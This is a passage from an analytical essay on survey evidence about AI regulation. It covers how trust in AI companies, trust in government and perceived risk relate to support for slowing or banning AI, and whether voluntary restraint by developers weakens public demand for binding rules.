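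Trust in the industry was more weakly linked to support for bans, at 0.11 SD, and the link was not significant after controlling for perceived risk. Among people who saw the same amount of danger, those who trusted the industry were about as likely to support a ban as those who didn't.

A person with the highest possible trust in the industry, two SDs above the average, illustrates how much this might matter. Average support for slowing AI was 4.79, on a scale with a midpoint of 4. The published figures imply roughly the following support for that person.

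| What the calculation adjusts for | Change per SD of trust | Implied support at maximum trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.41 SD | 3.5 |
| Personal traits, trust in government and trust in AI | −0.27 SD | 3.9 |
| The same, plus perceived risk | −0.14 SD | 4.4 |

The right row depends on whether perceived risk is a result of trust or a cause of it. If trusting a company makes people think AI is safer, and therefore see less need to slow it down, adjusting for perceived risk would hide part of trust's effect. But if some people find AI less frightening, and for that reason both trust its makers and oppose a slowdown, the adjustment is correct and the smallest figure is the best one.

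A survey taken at a single time can't show whether belief in self-restraint weakens demand for regulation. Some people may already dislike regulation and decide that companies must be trustworthy because the alternative is a government agency. Bullock and colleagues say they could not test causes with these data and call for experiments. Their survey also didn't ask whether people expect a company to hold back a dangerous model.

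### A survey in seven countries that found no link

A larger and more recent survey, by contrast, found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States whether AI requires regulation. Agreement averaged 5.28 out of 7, ranging from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China, with the United States at 5.40.

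The two results are compatible because the surveys asked different questions. For example, a pharmacist who thinks highly of AI companies might strongly agree that AI requires regulation, because she works in a regulated industry and assumes that a powerful technology needs rules. She might also oppose slowing AI down because she expects it to find new medicines. In the seven-country survey, she would answer the same way as someone who distrusts the companies, but in the American survey their answers would differ.

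The surveys also asked about different groups, one about technology companies in general and the other about companies that create AI. A link in the United States might not show up in the average across seven countries, and AI changed a great deal between 2023 and 2025.

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, so that researchers can measure how much each feature affects the choice. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed at either people's safety or innovation, came from either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

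Safety mattered most in people's choice of proposals. They were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation, but only about 3 points more likely if governments developed it instead of technology firms. In the workplace, they showed no clear preference between governments and firms.

Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government authority. Those in India and South Africa had no significant preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred the firms. Lundgren and Tallberg link the openness to private rules in Brazil and South Africa with earlier research, which found that people favour alternatives to the state where it is less able to govern complex technologies. If so, the Brazilians' preference may reflect doubt about the government more than confidence in the firms.

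People with high trust in technology companies had a weaker preference for government authority, though they still slightly preferred it. Together with the American results, this suggests that trust in companies affects how strict people want the rules to be and who they think should write them more than whether they want rules at all.

Respondents who correctly answered three factual questions about AI, including one that asked them to identify Anthropic as an AI company, preferred government authority to company control more strongly than the rest did. This fits the finding that heavy AI users in America trust companies more but want government involvement just as much.

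The experiment is limited evidence about frontier models. It offered people regulation that firms would develop, which sounds more binding than one company's decision to delay a release. None of its three topics was a model that could help someone build a weapon. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, though the results were slightly clearer among those who passed.

### The experiment nobody has done

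No published experiment seems to have tested whether news of an AI developer's restraint changes support for regulation. Researchers could easily adapt the design of the tuna experiment to do so. They could tell one group that a single developer had delayed a model that was good at hacking, and another that every leading developer had agreed to such delays. They could also vary the length of the delay between two weeks and six months. A control group would read about something unrelated. Everyone would then say whether developers should need government approval before releasing the most capable models.

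Researchers would need about 950 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, the same size as the smallest link between trust and support for slowing AI. This assumes that answers vary as much as they did in the 2023 survey. A study with two groups would therefore need about as many people as an ordinary national poll, and one with five groups would need nearly 5,000.

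Another useful group would read how an earlier promise turned out, for example that Anthropic once committed to pausing training and later dropped the commitment. Kolcava's results suggest that this would lower people's opinion of the company more than it would raise support for a law, but AI is a newer subject than plastic waste, and opinions about it may be easier to change.

### What Americans want now

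Whatever effect trust has on individuals, it hasn't made the public content with voluntary measures. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in a June 2026 survey of American voters, 65% preferred required government review of the most capable models and 22% preferred voluntary review. Voters also preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones, by 62% to 24%.

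The institute is a think tank that favours stronger AI regulation, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. But when Verasight asked people in the same month who should generally have the final say on safety, far more chose the government than the companies.

Verasight also described support for regulation as overwhelming regardless of political identification. One rule it asked about would require companies to publish the safety test results of their most powerful systems, which would let outsiders check some of the claims that people now have to take on trust.

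In the AI Policy Institute survey, most voters preferred mandatory standards both to no regulation (78% to 8%) and to an outright ban (66% to 21%). Support for banning a local data centre fell from 57% when the alternative was a centre with no AI-specific rules to 38% when the alternative came with mandatory safeguards.

That 19-point fall resembles preemption, since a milder option reduced support for a drastic one. But the milder option was also a binding rule. The survey didn't include an option in which the data centre's owner only promised to be careful, so it can't show whether a promise would have had the same effect.

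Voters also seem reluctant to wait for Congress. In the AI Policy Institute survey, only 16% wanted to stop states from making their own AI rules. Half would accept state rules until there is a federal law, and 20% would accept them permanently.

Demand for regulation was already high before most of the developers' well-known decisions to hold back. In spring 2025, 80% of Americans told Gallup that the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and about seven in ten told Quinnipiac that the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Annenberg's surveys found no drop in the share of people who held this view after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

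People can also welcome a voluntary promise without thinking it is enough. According to Ipsos' *Are the latest AI safeguards enough?*, most Americans supported the commitments that the first companies made to the White House in July 2023, but many said they didn't trust technology companies to develop AI responsibly. So a company is wrong to cite public approval of its promises as a reason not to pass a law.

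If most voters already want binding rules and Congress still hasn't passed them, weak public demand probably isn't the main obstacle. Preemption may matter more among officials, who decide whether a bill gets a vote. In the environmental experiments, officials did react to voluntary programmes, though less than activists did. However, only 11% of the first sample and 6% of the second worked at the federal level, and fewer than one in ten invited officials completed either survey. It would be risky to infer from these results how a senator would react to a briefing from OpenAI.

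### Distrust of the referee

Many Americans want the government to regulate AI but doubt that it can. In Pew's February survey, large majorities in both parties had little or no confidence in its ability to do so. People can hold both views if they still prefer government regulation to letting companies regulate themselves. But distrust of government could weaken demand for rules even if trust in the companies doesn't grow.

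In the American data, people with one SD more trust in government were 0.16 SD more supportive of slowing AI, after all adjustments. Bullock and colleagues measured that trust partly by asking whether governments have the power to enforce rules on AI. If the links are causal, a one-SD drop in trust in government would reduce support for slowing AI by about 0.25 points, slightly more than a one-SD rise in trust in the industry would.

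A company that opposes regulation might therefore achieve more by persuading people that officials are incompetent than by persuading them that it is careful. Some opponents of AI laws already argue that regulators can't keep up with the technology. Officials can also undermine public confidence in themselves. The government published no criteria for the June 2026 order that took Anthropic's models offline, and it lifted the order within three weeks, which won't have reassured anyone who doubted its judgement.

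The effect of trust in government is less certain than it appears from these figures. When the researchers used only the question that asked directly about trust in governments, the link with support for slowing AI fell by half, to 0.08 SD. In the seven-country survey, trust in government had no significant link with whether people thought AI requires regulation, but people who trusted their government had a stronger preference for putting government rather than firms in charge.

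This leaves room for a regulator that is neither a company nor an ordinary government department. Independent experts were by far the most trusted group in Anthropic's survey. A law could require developers to let outsiders test their models and have the government enforce the results, which might satisfy some people who don't trust officials to understand the tests.

### Can holding back a model raise demand for rules?

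A company that withholds a model because it could hack into hospitals also reveals that such a model exists. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* tested two opposing ideas about how voluntary action by companies affects support for a law. It might reduce support because people think the company has dealt with the problem, or increase it because people who had never thought about the problem now see that it needs a law.

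In two studies, announced changes to corporate practices could increase support for laws requiring those changes, though the effect depended on people's politics. What the proposed law would require also matters. Someone who hears that a company has stopped a harmful practice may well think that every company should have to stop. But in the tuna experiment, the proposed ban went much further than the companies' programme, so the programme could serve as a substitute for it.

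Both reactions are plausible for AI. A person told that Anthropic had delayed a model for six weeks to improve its safeguards might support a law requiring all developers to make such delays, and also see less reason to ban advanced models. A poll about only one of these policies would give a misleading picture of the announcement's effect.

The American data give a rough idea of how the reassurance and the alarm might balance. Perceived risk had the strongest link with support for slowing AI, with each SD of perceived risk associated with 0.49 SD more support. If we again assume that the links are causal, an announcement that raised trust in the industry by 0.3 SD would reduce support by 0.042 SD, and a rise in perceived risk of only 0.09 SD would cancel that out. The announcement would reduce demand for a slowdown only if it raised trust by more than three times as much as it raised perceived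 risk, both measured in SDs.

Trust in the industry had no significant link with support for bans in the full calculation, while perceived risk had an even stronger link, at 0.59 SD. An announcement that frightened people at all would probably increase support for a ban.

Developers often combine restraint with a request for regulation, as Anthropic did in November 2026. An endorsement from the regulated company might persuade people who normally oppose new rules, and *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* suggests that legislators could use such endorsements when informing the public. But only 9% of Americans told Verasight that AI companies propose rules mainly to protect the public, so many people may support regulation in general and still distrust rules that developers draft.

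Restraint is therefore most likely to weaken demand for regulation when it includes the whole industry and doesn't sound frightening. When Anthropic alone withheld Claude Mythos Preview, rivals carried on and the news was about thousands of flaws in the world's software. The voluntary accord that developers signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is much closer to the programmes that weakened demand in the environmental experiments. In it, the leading companies made the public a joint promise, which gave officials a reason to say that the industry was already dealing with the problem.
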